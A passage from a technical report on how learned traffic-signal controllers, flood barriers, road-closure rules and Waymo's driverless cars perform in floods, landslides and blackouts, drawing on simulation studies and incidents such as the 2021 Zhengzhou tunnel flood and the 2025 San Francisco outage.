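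A controller can perform badly in an emergency even if its travel time changes little. In T-REX, blockages on the grid increased travel time by 5% under a controller that picks phases at random, against 32% under IDQN, but drivers still took 256 seconds under the random controller, compared with 192 under IDQN. T-REX describes FMA2C as the most robust learned method, partly because its performance changed less. On the grid, however, FMA2C was slower than the fixed plan in both conditions.

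### Controllers that had never trained on a blockage

Nguyen and colleagues also froze controllers trained only on normal traffic and tested each on 100 runs with blockages. On the grid, IDQN's average rose from 152 seconds in normal traffic to 235 seconds with blockages, while the max-pressure rule's rose from 161 to 194. IDQN's results also varied far more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 90 seconds against 20 for max-pressure. That spread matters to a city that wants predictable signals in an emergency.

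In another experiment, the controllers trained on normal traffic and kept training after blockages began without warning. Just after the change, IDQN's travel time on the grid spiked from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds, the worst figure for any controller. Continued training may have contributed to the spike, since the frozen version averaged 235 seconds. MPLight's time rose by about 60 seconds and FMA2C's by about 25.

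With further training, IDQN gradually improved on the grid but remained volatile, while MPLight and FMA2C got worse. In the larger Ingolstadt network, FMA2C recovered and settled at about 303 seconds, against 334 for the greedy rule and 309 for the fixed plan. But it trained on blockages for 1,400 simulated hours, equivalent to 58 days of continuous incidents. IDQN trained for 100 hours, or more than four days. A controller can't gather that much experience during a flood, though engineers could train it in a simulator beforehand.

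### Why practising on incidents often failed to help

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) concluded that learned controllers "need to experience these scenarios during training" to cope with demand surges, incidents and sensor failures. That study, two of whose authors later worked on T-REX, covered a single junction. Newer results from training on disruptions across whole networks are less encouraging.

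In all four networks in the table, incident training reduced FMA2C's average travel time during later incidents. For IDQN and MPLight, it did so in only two of eight comparisons. In Ingolstadt, IDQN averaged 285 seconds with blockages after normal training and 453 after incident training. Some other differences were too small to mean much. On the grid, for instance, IDQN averaged 235 seconds after normal training and 239 after incident training, while individual runs varied by 80 or 90 seconds.

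Nguyen and colleagues think that the controllers overfitted to the particular blockages in training, which varied in place, timing and severity. The inputs may also explain part of the failure. IDQN receives queues, speeds and waiting times for the lanes approaching its junction, but nothing that identifies an incident. A queue that will clear on green can therefore look the same as one behind a blockage, and adding blockages to the training doesn't add the information needed to tell them apart.

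The frozen controllers also came from single training runs, which the researchers selected by training performance. Another run might have produced a controller with a different weakness. The results show that training on incidents is unreliable for these methods, but they don't rule out that better inputs or more varied incidents could make it reliable.

### Adapting quickly to new demand

MetaLight, a method that another team introduced in 2020, takes a different approach. It trains a controller to be easy to adjust rather than good in every condition. Suppose $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $U_i(\theta)$ for the parameters after a few updates on new traffic pattern $i$. The general idea is to find

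$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_i\big[L_i(U_i(\theta))\big],$$

where $L_i$ measures error on pattern $i$. Training therefore judges the starting parameters by how well the controller works after a short adaptation.

Taschin and colleagues tested MetaLight at one simulated junction. They trained it on 25 variations of five traffic patterns and tested it on five others. Three had different shares of traffic turning left or going straight, and two had 30% more traffic. Adapting MetaLight took about two minutes, compared with about two hours to train a new controller, but travel times were 4% to 22% longer with the adapted controller.

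In one of the high-volume tests, adaptation was much better than using a controller unchanged. A controller trained for different traffic took 245 seconds without adaptation, compared with 153 for MetaLight and 147 for the retrained controller. In one of the tests with different turning shares, however, the unchanged controller was faster than MetaLight, taking 83 seconds compared with 96.

MetaLight generally did worse as the new traffic moved further from the training traffic. To measure this, Taschin and colleagues computed the share of vehicles making each movement and compared the shares by

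$$D=\sum_i P_{\text{train}}(i)\log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(i)}{P_{\text{test}}(i)}.$$

If 80% of cars go straight and 20% turn left in training, but the split in use is 50–50, $D$ is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. MetaLight's performance was steady up to a $D$ of about 0.12. The worst result, the 22% increase, occurred at 0.209.

This distance is a poor warning of disasters. It depends only on the shares, so it stays at zero when every flow doubles, or when cars arrive in the usual pattern but the exit road has flooded. In *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, Taschin and Tonguz (2025) replaced it with a measure based on a standard formula for comparing traffic volumes. Across 20 simulated scenarios, larger distances consistently went with longer travel times and fewer vehicles served, for both an actuated controller and a learned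 one. But the new measure still describes demand, so it wouldn't detect a flooded exit until drivers changed their routes.

Taschin and colleagues offer a plausible reason for MetaLight's failures. Each update mainly links a reward to the decision just before it. If a poorly chosen green light causes a jam twelve decisions later, a handful of updates may be too few to connect the two. In their tests, three updates worked better than one, but performance began to deteriorate beyond three.

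The results on recorded traffic are harder to interpret. The researchers used morning, midday and afternoon traffic counts from a junction in Orem, Utah. They write that an unchanged controller beat MetaLight in the afternoon peak in both experiments. Their results table supports this for training on midday traffic (85 seconds for the unchanged controller and 90 for MetaLight) but shows the reverse for training on morning traffic (102 seconds and 96). In another test, MetaLight took 68 seconds and the controller retrained for that traffic took 82, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

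All four researchers list the company Virtual Traffic Lights as an affiliation, as do both researchers who wrote the later paper on distance. They may therefore have a commercial interest in how competing methods perform. That doesn't make the result wrong, but an independent team should repeat the test, preferably at more than one junction.

### More varied training

Engineers can instead train a controller on a wider range of traffic from the start. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* compared a controller trained on one demand pattern with another trained on three. It tested both at a hypothetical four-way junction, using three patterns absent from training. The comparison with actuated control was demanding because the researchers optimised that control separately for each test pattern.

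Two learned controllers, one trained on a single traffic pattern and the other on three, both did well on an unseen pattern that resembled their training traffic. On the least similar pattern, the single-pattern controller caused longer eastbound delays than actuated control. The three-pattern controller beat actuated control for most movements, especially the busiest. Its performance levelled off after about 1,250 simulated hours of training, compared with 500 for the single-pattern controller.

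The learned controller did slightly worse than actuated control for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each. Its reward adds up delay over all vehicles, so a movement with few vehicles has little influence on the total. This is reasonable on a normal day, but in a disaster those 60 vehicles might include ambulances or the only cars leaving a threatened street. Someone would then have to change the reward or override the signals to prioritize them.

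The study also restricted demand to a range from half the junction's capacity to slightly above capacity. When demand is well above capacity, most phases run to their maximum green, and both learned and actuated control behave much like a fixed plan. Detoured traffic after a road closure could easily push demand that high. Better timing may then change who waits, but it can't stop the queue from growing.

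Another method concentrates training on the demand that a controller handles worst. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, used eight demand scenarios on a 3×3 grid based on central Athens. In general form, such a method looks for a policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\min_\pi\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\sum_i q_i\,C_i(\pi),$$

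where $C_i$ is the congestion in scenario $i$, $q_i$ is its weight and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of mixtures that the engineers consider possible. Pei and colleagues estimated the worst mixtures for an existing controller and trained it further on those. On the worst-performing cases, this cut queues by up to 51%. The controller also improved on its predecessor in a road network that it hadn't trained on.

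This protects against an unlucky combination of known scenarios but, like any reweighting, can't add a landslide if none of the eight scenarios includes one. It may still help when a landslide's consequences resemble one of those scenarios, such as heavy flow from one direction.

### Including the damage in the input

The best results for severe disruption come from a controller that receives information about the damage. In *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience* (*Engineering*, 2026), Xiang, Yang and colleagues trained a DQN to adjust how the signals divide green time. Its input includes each road's capacity as well as its flow, so it can learn to respond differently to the same queue depending on whether the road has its full capacity or only a quarter of it.

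The simulation also includes travellers who change their routes and departure times based on earlier trips. The reward uses a relative area index, which adds up the gap between the disrupted network's performance and its normal level until the network settles. A deep loss that ends quickly can therefore score the same as a shallow one that lasts longer. This reward is useful only if training includes disruptions, so the study tests how well the controller prepares for a known kind of damage rather than how it responds to a wholly new one.

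AlphaGalileo reports tests in which selected roads lost 25%, 50% or 75% of their capacity. On the Sioux Falls network, the controller had the lowest loss at every level of damage. In one severe case, traffic settled after 38 rounds of adjustment by travellers, against 49 to 70 under three conventional methods, and the total loss was 50% to 69% lower. A round isn't a calendar day, so these counts don't give a recovery time for a real city. On a larger network based on Anaheim, the loss under severe disruption was 45% to 59% lower.

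Part of the gain came from the reward. In another severe case, training on the area index led to a 15% smaller loss than training on total travel cost alone. But the comparison covered only three conventional methods, fixed-time control and two formulas for allocating green time according to flow or capacity, and omitted the greedy rule that did well in T-REX. Even the severe case left a quarter of each road's capacity, whereas a landslide may leave none.

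In the field, the controller also needs capacity figures. Detectors count vehicles but don't directly measure how many the road could carry. Software could estimate this from how quickly a standing queue clears, but after the damage it would need several minutes of readings or a report from staff. With wrong figures, the controller could send traffic towards a closed road.

### Missing and corrupted readings

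Every controller described so far depends on its sensors. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) observes that earlier work on robust signal control has focused on noisy readings rather than changes in demand. Yet *DiffLight* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most signal-control studies assume complete and continuous data from all the surrounding junctions. In an experiment in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023), a DQN performed worse when some readings were missing.

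*RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repairs the readings before they reach the controller. It uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to remove noise from damaged examples, to fill in missing values and try to undo deliberate tampering. The controller is left unchanged. In tests on real-world datasets, the system improved recovery by up to 50.43%, but that figure doesn't measure performance when both the readings and the road network have changed.

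A repair model of this kind could make signal control worse after a road closure. Suppose a detector on a buried road correctly reports zero cars while every detector around it reports heavy traffic. In ordinary data, that combination usually means a broken detector, so the software might replace the zero with a normal flow. RobustLight keeps training its diffusion model while it operates, which might reduce this error over time, but in the first hour it would have few readings from the network with the road closed. Software can't reliably distinguish a closed road from a broken detector unless it also receives information about the road.

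Chen and colleagues use a single model to repair incomplete data and choose the signal phase, and report that it controlled traffic effectively on five datasets with various kinds of missing data. Other researchers switch to a simpler cyclic policy when the readings become poor. All of these methods assume that some useful data remain and that the signals still have power.

### Language models at the junction

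A large language model (LLM) can use information that detectors don't provide, such as a message that "the underpass east of the junction has flooded", to distinguish situations that look identical in the queue data. The model has also learned from text about floods, ambulances and road closures, so its training may cover events that are new to the traffic data.

*Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes the simplest of these controllers. LLMLight turns the traffic state into a written prompt, and an LLM reasons step by step before selecting a phase. CoLLMLight uses several such agents across a road network and varies how much they cooperate based on congestion. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) cites more recent designs, including VLMLight, which uses a model that can process images, and SignalClaw, in which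 an LLM helps produce control rules that people can read.

The most relevant test is in *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei and Yang, 2026). When an unforeseen incident occurs, an LLM adjusts a conventional controller instead of setting the lights itself. Wei and Yang simulated an ambulance that needed priority and elderly pedestrians who needed more time to cross. The table shows their results with the max-pressure rule when traffic exceeded the junction's capacity.

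| Method | Ambulance delay, DeepSeek-V3 | Ambulance delay, ChatGPT-4o | Crossing rate, DeepSeek-V3 | Crossing rate, ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure alone (no LLM) | 97.6 s | 97.6 s | 30% | 30% |
| With LLM, no step-by-step reasoning | 65.1 s | 71.5 s | 4% | 16% |
| Full system, first encounter | 5.2 s | 71.0 s | 84% | 98% |
| Full system, second encounter | 0 s | 6.3 s | 99% | 99% |

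A system's first attempt matters most for events it has never observed, because in a disaster there may be no second. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system cut the ambulance's delay to about 5 seconds on its first attempt. With ChatGPT-4o, it did hardly better at first than the version without step-by-step reasoning, although it improved greatly on its second attempt. A city therefore couldn't assume that a design would work equally well with a different LLM.

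Adding an LLM sometimes made the result worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, both models reduced the crossing rate. In moderate traffic, they also increased the ambulance's delay, from 9.1 seconds to 12.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 11.1 with ChatGPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Giving an ambulance a green light or an elderly pedestrian more time to cross is also a local and familiar problem. After a flood, the right timing at one junction depends on closures and queues several kilometres away, and reports of them may be late or contradictory. An LLM can use a correct report that an underpass has flooded, but without one it has the same ambiguous queue data as any other controller.

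### How closely a blocked lane resembles a disaster

Poor results on blocked lanes are more informative than good ones. If a controller becomes erratic when two stationary vehicles block a street for half an hour, a city has little reason to trust it when a storm closes twenty streets. Passing the test shows only that the controller can handle two local blockages while sensors, power and most of the road network still work.

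T-REX most closely matches the first hour after a landslide in a city. It represents one road suddenly losing capacity, drivers finding out at different times, and queues spreading to neighbouring junctions. However, its blockages clear much sooner than a landslide would. With an average duration of 34 minutes, only about 18% would last more than an hour, and practically none would last a day.

A landslide that closes a road for weeks may become easier for a learned controller to handle as time passes. Once drivers settle on new routes, the main change at most junctions is in demand, so the evidence on varied training becomes more relevant than T-REX. Engineers also have time to retrain the controller on the new traffic or write a new fixed plan, though neither will make much difference on a rural detour with few signals.

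Floods match the tests less well. As roads close and reopen, the controller may face a different network before it has adapted to the last one. T-REX also doesn't model changes in the number of trips. Xiang and colleagues come closer by letting travellers change when they leave, but these travellers adjust from one trip to the next rather than during a storm. A flood can also disable detectors on the roads where the controller most needs readings, and T-REX leaves sensor failures for later work.

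None of these tests covers a blackout, because a policy can't control signals that have no power. The simulations are relevant only to junctions around the edge of the affected area, where the signals still work but traffic arrives irregularly from streets whose signals are out. A controller trained with working signals nearby may never have encountered this pattern.

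## Closing roads and coping with blackouts in practice

In the simulations, researchers chose which lanes to block and when to reopen them. In a real disaster, people or software have to detect the danger, judge how likely it is, decide whether to close a road, and keep vehicles out. Several recent failures happened at the later steps, after a sensor or forecaster had detected the danger.

### A tunnel that closed too late

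On 20 July 2021, 624 mm of rain fell on the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, almost as much as it gets in an average year. The Jingguang expressway tunnel flooded, drowning six people and submerging 247 cars. Sixth Tone's *Officials 'Deliberately' Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds* summarises the official inquiry, which found that officials had closed the tunnel too slowly. Floodwater was already surging in when they closed it at 4:16 pm, and by 5:30 pm most of the tunnel was under water.

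The city had two "smart" systems that might have helped, according to South China Morning Post's *China floods*. One, installed the previous December, combined water-level sensors with weather and river data to notify city departments of danger. It used "intelligent analysis", which may or may not mean a trained model. The other monitored the tunnel with cameras and sensors, and an official media report claimed a month before the flood that it could send alerts to phones. Both systems were for monitoring and warning rather than controlling traffic.

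A week after the flood, nobody outside the city government knew whether these systems had failed to issue warnings or officials had ignored the warnings. Sixth Tone's summary of the inquiry doesn't settle this. Even if the systems failed, the city had other warnings. The South China Morning Post reports that the city's weather service sent five red alerts, the highest level, and the authorities still didn't suspend schools or traffic.

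The decision failed. According to the next day's *Zhengzhou Daily*, the city raised its flood response from level IV to level II at 11 am and to level I, the most serious, at 4:30 pm. By then the tunnel had been shut for 14 minutes. *Measures needed to minimize risk* (Hou, 2021) includes a driver's account of water pouring into the tunnel at about 4 pm and lifting his wheels off the road. The inquiry found that senior officials had assumed the city would never face such a storm, so people, too, can fail to extrapolate beyond their experience.

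Execution also failed, because closing the entrance did not help the drivers already inside. Traffic had jammed near the exit, and Sixth Tone reports that police and transport staff were slow to evacuate the cars. A car takes three minutes to drive through a 2 km tunnel at 40 km/h but 24 minutes at 5 km/h, so a control centre that sees a queue at the exit should close the entrance earlier and give the exit more green time.

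Better drainage would probably not have kept the tunnel from flooding. Hou reports that 2,000 rescuers took five days to pump out more than 600,000 cubic metres of water, or about 5,000 cubic metres an hour. Even if the water had taken six hours to enter, it would have come in about 20 times as fast as they pumped it out.

### When the risk justifies a closure

Officials rarely know that a road will flood, so they have to decide how large a risk justifies closing it. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger occurs during the proposed closure, $C$ the cost of closing, and $L$ the loss that closing would avoid if the danger did occur. Keeping the road open has an expected avoidable loss of $pL$. Closing it costs $C$ whether or not the water arrives. Closing is the cheaper choice when $pL>C$, or

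$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 cars an hour use an underpass and a two-hour closure delays each of them by ten minutes. The 1,200 drivers lose 200 hours, which costs $4,000 at $20 an hour. If a flood with the road open would cause an average loss of $1 million, mostly because somebody might drown, closing the road is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 0.4%. The city should therefore close the underpass even when that chance is only 1 in 200.

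Following this rule produces many closures that look needless. If the chance of a flood is 1% each time, 100 closures cost $400,000 and prevent one $1 million loss on average. But there is an 82% chance that no flood occurs during any of the first 20 closures. An official who faces complaints after each one may start waiting for stronger evidence and so stop following the rule.

Needless closures can also make later ones less effective. If a tenth of drivers go around the barrier, closing the road avoids $900,000 of the loss, and the threshold rises slightly to 0.44%. If half the drivers ignore the barrier after repeated false alarms, the threshold rises to 0.8%. A city can reduce this problem by physically blocking the road and by explaining afterwards how close the water came.

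Traffic forecasts determine $C$. In the earlier example of two roads into a city, closing road A sent all 1,800 cars an hour to road B and increased the trip from 18 to 34 minutes. Each hour of closure therefore adds 480 hours of driving time, worth $9,600. A forecaster that expected the usual traffic on road B would have estimated this cost as zero. A forecaster that overestimated the delay could lead a city to keep a dangerous road open.

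The detour may also be dangerous. If it passes through another underpass that floods in the same storms, closing the first road moves some of the risk to the detour, and $L$ has to be reduced accordingly. The operator should then compare plans for the whole network, including closing both roads.

Sometimes the best choice is to wait ten minutes for a better radar reading. Waiting is reasonable only if staff would still have time to close the road and let the last cars out before the water arrives. If that takes 25 minutes, a forecast that becomes certain 15 minutes before the flood is too late.

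In Zhengzhou, an earlier closure was justified under almost any plausible assumptions. Wang Jia, Liu Jiahong and colleagues (2026, in the Chinese journal *Water Resources Protection*) used a Bayesian network, which combines the probabilities of linked events, to estimate a 48% chance of severe flooding in the northern tunnel in that storm. If a six-hour closure had delayed 6,000 cars an hour by 15 minutes each, it would have cost $90,000, with time valued at $10 an hour. At $15,000 each, the 247 cars alone were worth $3.7 million, so closure was justified if the chance of severe flooding exceeded about 2.4%, even before counting any deaths. The 48% comes from a model built after the flood, but a forecast a tenth as high would still have justified closing the tunnel.

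### Barriers that close automatically

An automatic barrier avoids the kind of slow decision that led to deaths in Zhengzhou. Guangzhou's Huangpu district has used such barriers in 19 tunnels since July 2020, according to Hou. Electronic gauges and ultrasonic sensors measure the water depth, and the system responds at fixed thresholds rather than learned ones. At 10 cm it flashes lights and broadcasts a warning, and at 27 cm it closes the road with gates.

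Such a barrier can work in a storm larger than any on record because its gates close when the water reaches 27 cm, whatever the storm. It needs no rainfall forecast or data from past floods. But the speed of the flood still matters. In the earlier underpass example, water rose by 60 cm an hour, which would trigger the warning after 10 minutes and the gates after 27. A driver entering just before the gates closed would have three minutes before the water reached 30 cm, the assumed depth at which many cars stall. If leaves had blocked the pumps, the water would rise three times as fast and the driver would have only one minute.

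A barrier could allow for this by using the speed of the rise as well as the depth. For example, it could close when

$$h+5\,\frac{dh}{dt}\ge 30,$$

where $h$ is the depth in centimetres and $dh/dt$ is its rise in centimetres a minute. This keeps at least five minutes in hand if the rise stays steady. The gates would close at 25 cm in the slower flood and at 15 cm in the faster one. The cost is a few more needless closures when water rises quickly and then drains.

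The evidence that these barriers work is weak. Hou gives the thresholds but no figures on how often the Huangpu gates have closed, how often they failed, or whether drivers obeyed them. Zhan Xuezhao, a tunnel engineer, told Hou that such a system could be effective when the rain is not too heavy, but that it was "very hard" to say whether it would work in a flood like Zhengzhou's. He still thought that closing underground roads quickly and warning people was more important than relying on drainage.

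Giving an automatic barrier two kinds of sensor helps when one is faulty, but a power cut could stop both sensors and the motors that move the gates. The barrier also can't detect whether a queue has trapped cars behind it, so a camera or a person is needed to confirm that the tunnel is clear, and anyone inside needs a way out.

### Roads below unstable slopes

Closing a road only after a landslide reaches it is too late to protect anyone in the slide's path. Road authorities therefore close roads based on rainfall or ground movement, and accept that many closures will end without a slide.

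Japan closes some stretches of national highway when the rain accumulated during a storm passes that stretch's limit. The rule followed a disaster in August 1968, when debris swept two coaches off a highway into the Hida River and killed 104 people. It requires no trained model, but it can leave a road open during a short cloudburst. If the limit is 200 mm, steady rain at 25 mm an hour closes the road after eight hours, but two hours of rain at 80 mm an hour do not. That cloudburst is seven times as intense as the illustrative landslide threshold given earlier, so a second limit on hourly rain would help.

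The closure rule also shows why a regional landslide warning is often too vague for a road operator. Suppose a mountain road carries 2,000 vehicles a day and its detour adds 40 minutes to each trip. If an hour of delay per vehicle is valued at $20, closing the road for a day costs about $27,000. If a slide onto the open road would cause an avoidable loss averaging $2 million, closure is justified when the chance of a slide that day exceeds about 1.3%.

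In the earlier example, each of the most dangerous slopes had a 1-in-275 (0.36%) chance of failing on a day with a warning, which is too low to justify closing the road for one slope. But if five such slopes stand above the same road, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.8%, and the operator should close the road. A single slope can also justify closure if a tiltmeter shows that it is accelerating and its chance of failure has risen to 10%, well above the threshold.

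Measuring a slope's movement can give people time to leave before it collapses. Geologists monitored the mountainside above the Swiss village of Brienz with radar and other instruments, and the authorities evacuated the village in May 2023. The slope collapsed on the night of 15 June, burying the road and stopping just short of the houses, and nobody was hurt. However, the residents had been away for about five weeks, which would be a long time to close an important road. In November 2024 the authorities evacuated the village again because they feared another part of the slope would collapse, but it did not collapse that winter.

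Such a policy is hard to evaluate because a slide onto an empty road injures nobody, and a closure without a slide looks like a mistake. To estimate $p$ or the number of needless closures, an agency needs to record every closure and every slide, including slides onto roads it had left open.

### When the signals go dark

Closing roads does little to help in a blackout, because the roads remain passable and the danger is spread across every junction without working signals. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo runs the city's largest fleet of driverless taxis, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes gridlock as signals failed along major corridors. Police had to direct traffic, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

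Few cases of adaptive signals going through a flood or blackout are well documented. San Francisco's blackout affected a large signal network, but public accounts describe the lost power and the stalled taxis rather than the software that timed the lights.

When a traffic signal goes dark, California requires drivers to stop and proceed when it is safe, much as at a four-way stop. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should treat the junction as unmarked and take great care. Either rule can work on a quiet street, but a four-way stop handles far fewer cars than a working signal. Suppose a signal serves two lanes at a time and each releases a car every two seconds. The junction would pass 3,600 cars an hour if no time were lost when the lights change. If drivers instead take turns and one enters every 2.5 seconds, it passes 1,440. With 2,500 cars an hour arriving, the queue grows by 1,060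 cars every hour.

A signal controller outside the blackout can help by sending fewer cars towards the dark junctions. If the next junction can pass only 1,440 cars an hour, sending it more than that with a longer green just moves the queue forward, where it may block another street. A controller trained to shorten its own queue might lengthen the green anyway. An operator could prevent this by limiting the flow into the affected area, without retraining the controller.

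A battery in the signal cabinet avoids the problem for a few hours. Suppose a junction with LED lights uses 400 watts and its battery stores 2.4 kilowatt-hours. The battery can run the lights normally for six hours. If the lights switch to flashing red at 100 watts after three hours, the battery lasts 15 hours in total, but the junction works only as a four-way stop while they flash. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo treats noon to 11 pm as the peak of the San Francisco outage. If this junction had run normally on its battery from noon, its lights would have gone out at 6 pm, after sunset on one of the shortest days of the year.

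An adaptive system also needs backup power for its detectors, the mobile network and the control centre. If only the cabinet has power, the controller can still run a stored plan, which may be good enough. So a city with a limited budget would probably gain more by putting batteries at its busiest junctions than by improving the policy that controls their signals on a normal day.

### Seven thousand dark signals

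Waymo's cars performed badly in the blackout even though their designers had prepared them for dark signals. The cars treat these signals as four-way stops, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says its fleet handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the outage caused a spike in requests, the staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

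A robotaxi fleet doesn't time signals or decide where other drivers go, so it isn't a traffic-management system, and its failure doesn't show how a learned signal controller would behave. The driving software relies heavily on trained models, but the failure came from a confirmation procedure that Waymo had designed and from a shortage of people to carry it out.

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area during the peak period. It also said that a car with a pending request waits until an agent answers. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number probably also counts stoppages, since it far exceeds the number of cars.

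The 7,000 successes don't offset these stoppages, because a single car stopped in the wrong place can do a lot of harm. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo was also late to pause the service. At 4 pm it told reporters that its cars were still serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). At 5:46 pm the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck. Waymo paused the service at 6 pm, but the mayor apparently didn't get a clear answer about the fleet until 8:24 pm.

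Waymo says its procedure had worked during smaller outages. That was weak evidence about a larger outage, in which cars can send requests faster than remote agents can answer them. Suppose five agents can each answer 48 requests an hour, for a total of 240, and cars ask for confirmation at one dark signal in ten. If the fleet reaches 1,500 dark signals in an hour, it sends 150 requests and gets prompt answers. If it reaches 3,000, it sends 300, so after an hour 60 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an agent. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it had for its fleet.

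In the Chinese trial of a language model at ten junctions, human experts approved timing plans before use. That is manageable for one plan a day, but a flood could produce requests from hundreds of junctions within minutes. A traffic control centre that relies on human approval needs either enough staff to handle such a surge or a safe rule for requests that nobody answers.

The shared software made the surge worse. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't all wait for the same few people. A city that copies one learned policy to every junction would face a similar risk, since a condition that causes errors in one copy may cause them in many at once.

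Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. The first change resembles giving a signal controller information about damaged roads, which produced some of the better results in simulation. It should reduce the number of requests if the outage information is accurate and prompt. It may not help in an earthquake, when a dark signal could stand beside a damaged road or a collapsed building.

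The public record contains more testimony than official findings. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission both said soon after the blackout that they were looking into it. The department was also preparing standards for remote drivers. In comments to the commission, SFMTA, the city's streets and transit agency, acknowledged that San Francisco's records could not fully show how the cars affected emergency response. At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

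### Detecting water and driving in

Waymo's cars also had trouble with floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

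Here the sensing worked well enough to identify a possible danger, but the decision failed. Slowing down is a reasonable response to shallow water or poor grip, but not to deep water. The closure rule applies to a single car too. Suppose stopping and turning round would cost $50 in delay, while driving into deep water would cause an average loss of $100,000. The car should stop if the chance of deep water is above 0.05%. Once software has classified water as "potentially untraversable", the chance is probably already above that threshold.

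Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected driving systems. It had already applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, changing the cars' maps and adding weather rules to keep them off fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. This remedy did not correct the fault that let the cars drive into water they had detected. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, lists the final remedy as under development and instructs Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

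A month after the San Antonio incident, the interim remedy failed in Atlanta. On 20 May a sudden storm flooded streets before the weather service had issued a flash-flood advisory, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo said that these advisories were only one of its inputs, but rules that keep cars out of flood-prone places work only if some input reveals the danger in time. With no advisory issued, the cars again had to recognise the water and stop.

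One passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck three times on one trip. The car first pulled over into a flooded car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it took the deeper right lane of a flooded stretch under a bridge, although traffic in the left lane was moving fairly easily. The movement of the other cars gave some indication of the depth, much as a detector beyond a junction would reveal a blocked exit. It is unclear whether the software did not use this information or gave it too little weight.

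Measuring the depth of water on a road is difficult for any car. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV in *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that water can scatter the light from a car's laser sensors and that cars generally lack equipment for estimating the depth of a puddle. A fixed gauge at a known low point avoids most of this difficulty because it measures the depth where vehicles have to pass. A city could share the gauge's readings with both human drivers and driverless fleets.

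Waymo then relied more on suspending service. It paused operations in six southern cities in May after floods and forecasts of more heavy rain. On 18 November 2026 it suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 am, after cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of them caused traffic jams. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but these steps did not keep every car out of the water.

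Suspending a service is also easier for a taxi company than for a city. Waymo can send its cars back to their depots and leave passengers to find another way home. If a city stops managing traffic, people will still be on the roads, including ambulance crews and residents leaving flooded streets, so its software needs a way to keep working with less information.

Closing a road protects a driverless car only if the car recognises the closure. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). In November, California ordered the company off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Construction zones are planned and marked, unlike most flood closures.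 A city that closes a flooded road therefore has to send the closure as data to driverless fleets and navigation services, while a barrier stops vehicles that don't receive the data.

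## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and handing over control

Signal software, like a driverless car, can miss a road closure. But it may detect from its own data that conditions have changed, and then switch to a simpler mode or call a person. Detecting the change, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, is a more modest aim than forecasting a flood, because the software only has to establish that its model no longer applies.

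### Distance from the training data

The most direct method compares current readings with those in the training data. Suppose two detectors stand at either end of a stretch of road, and their counts normally rise and fall together. The software records the average readings $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much the readings vary and how closely they move together. It then computes how far a new set of readings $x$ lies from the average:

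$$d=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

An alarm goes off when $d$ passes a limit that, say, only one training example in a thousand exceeded.

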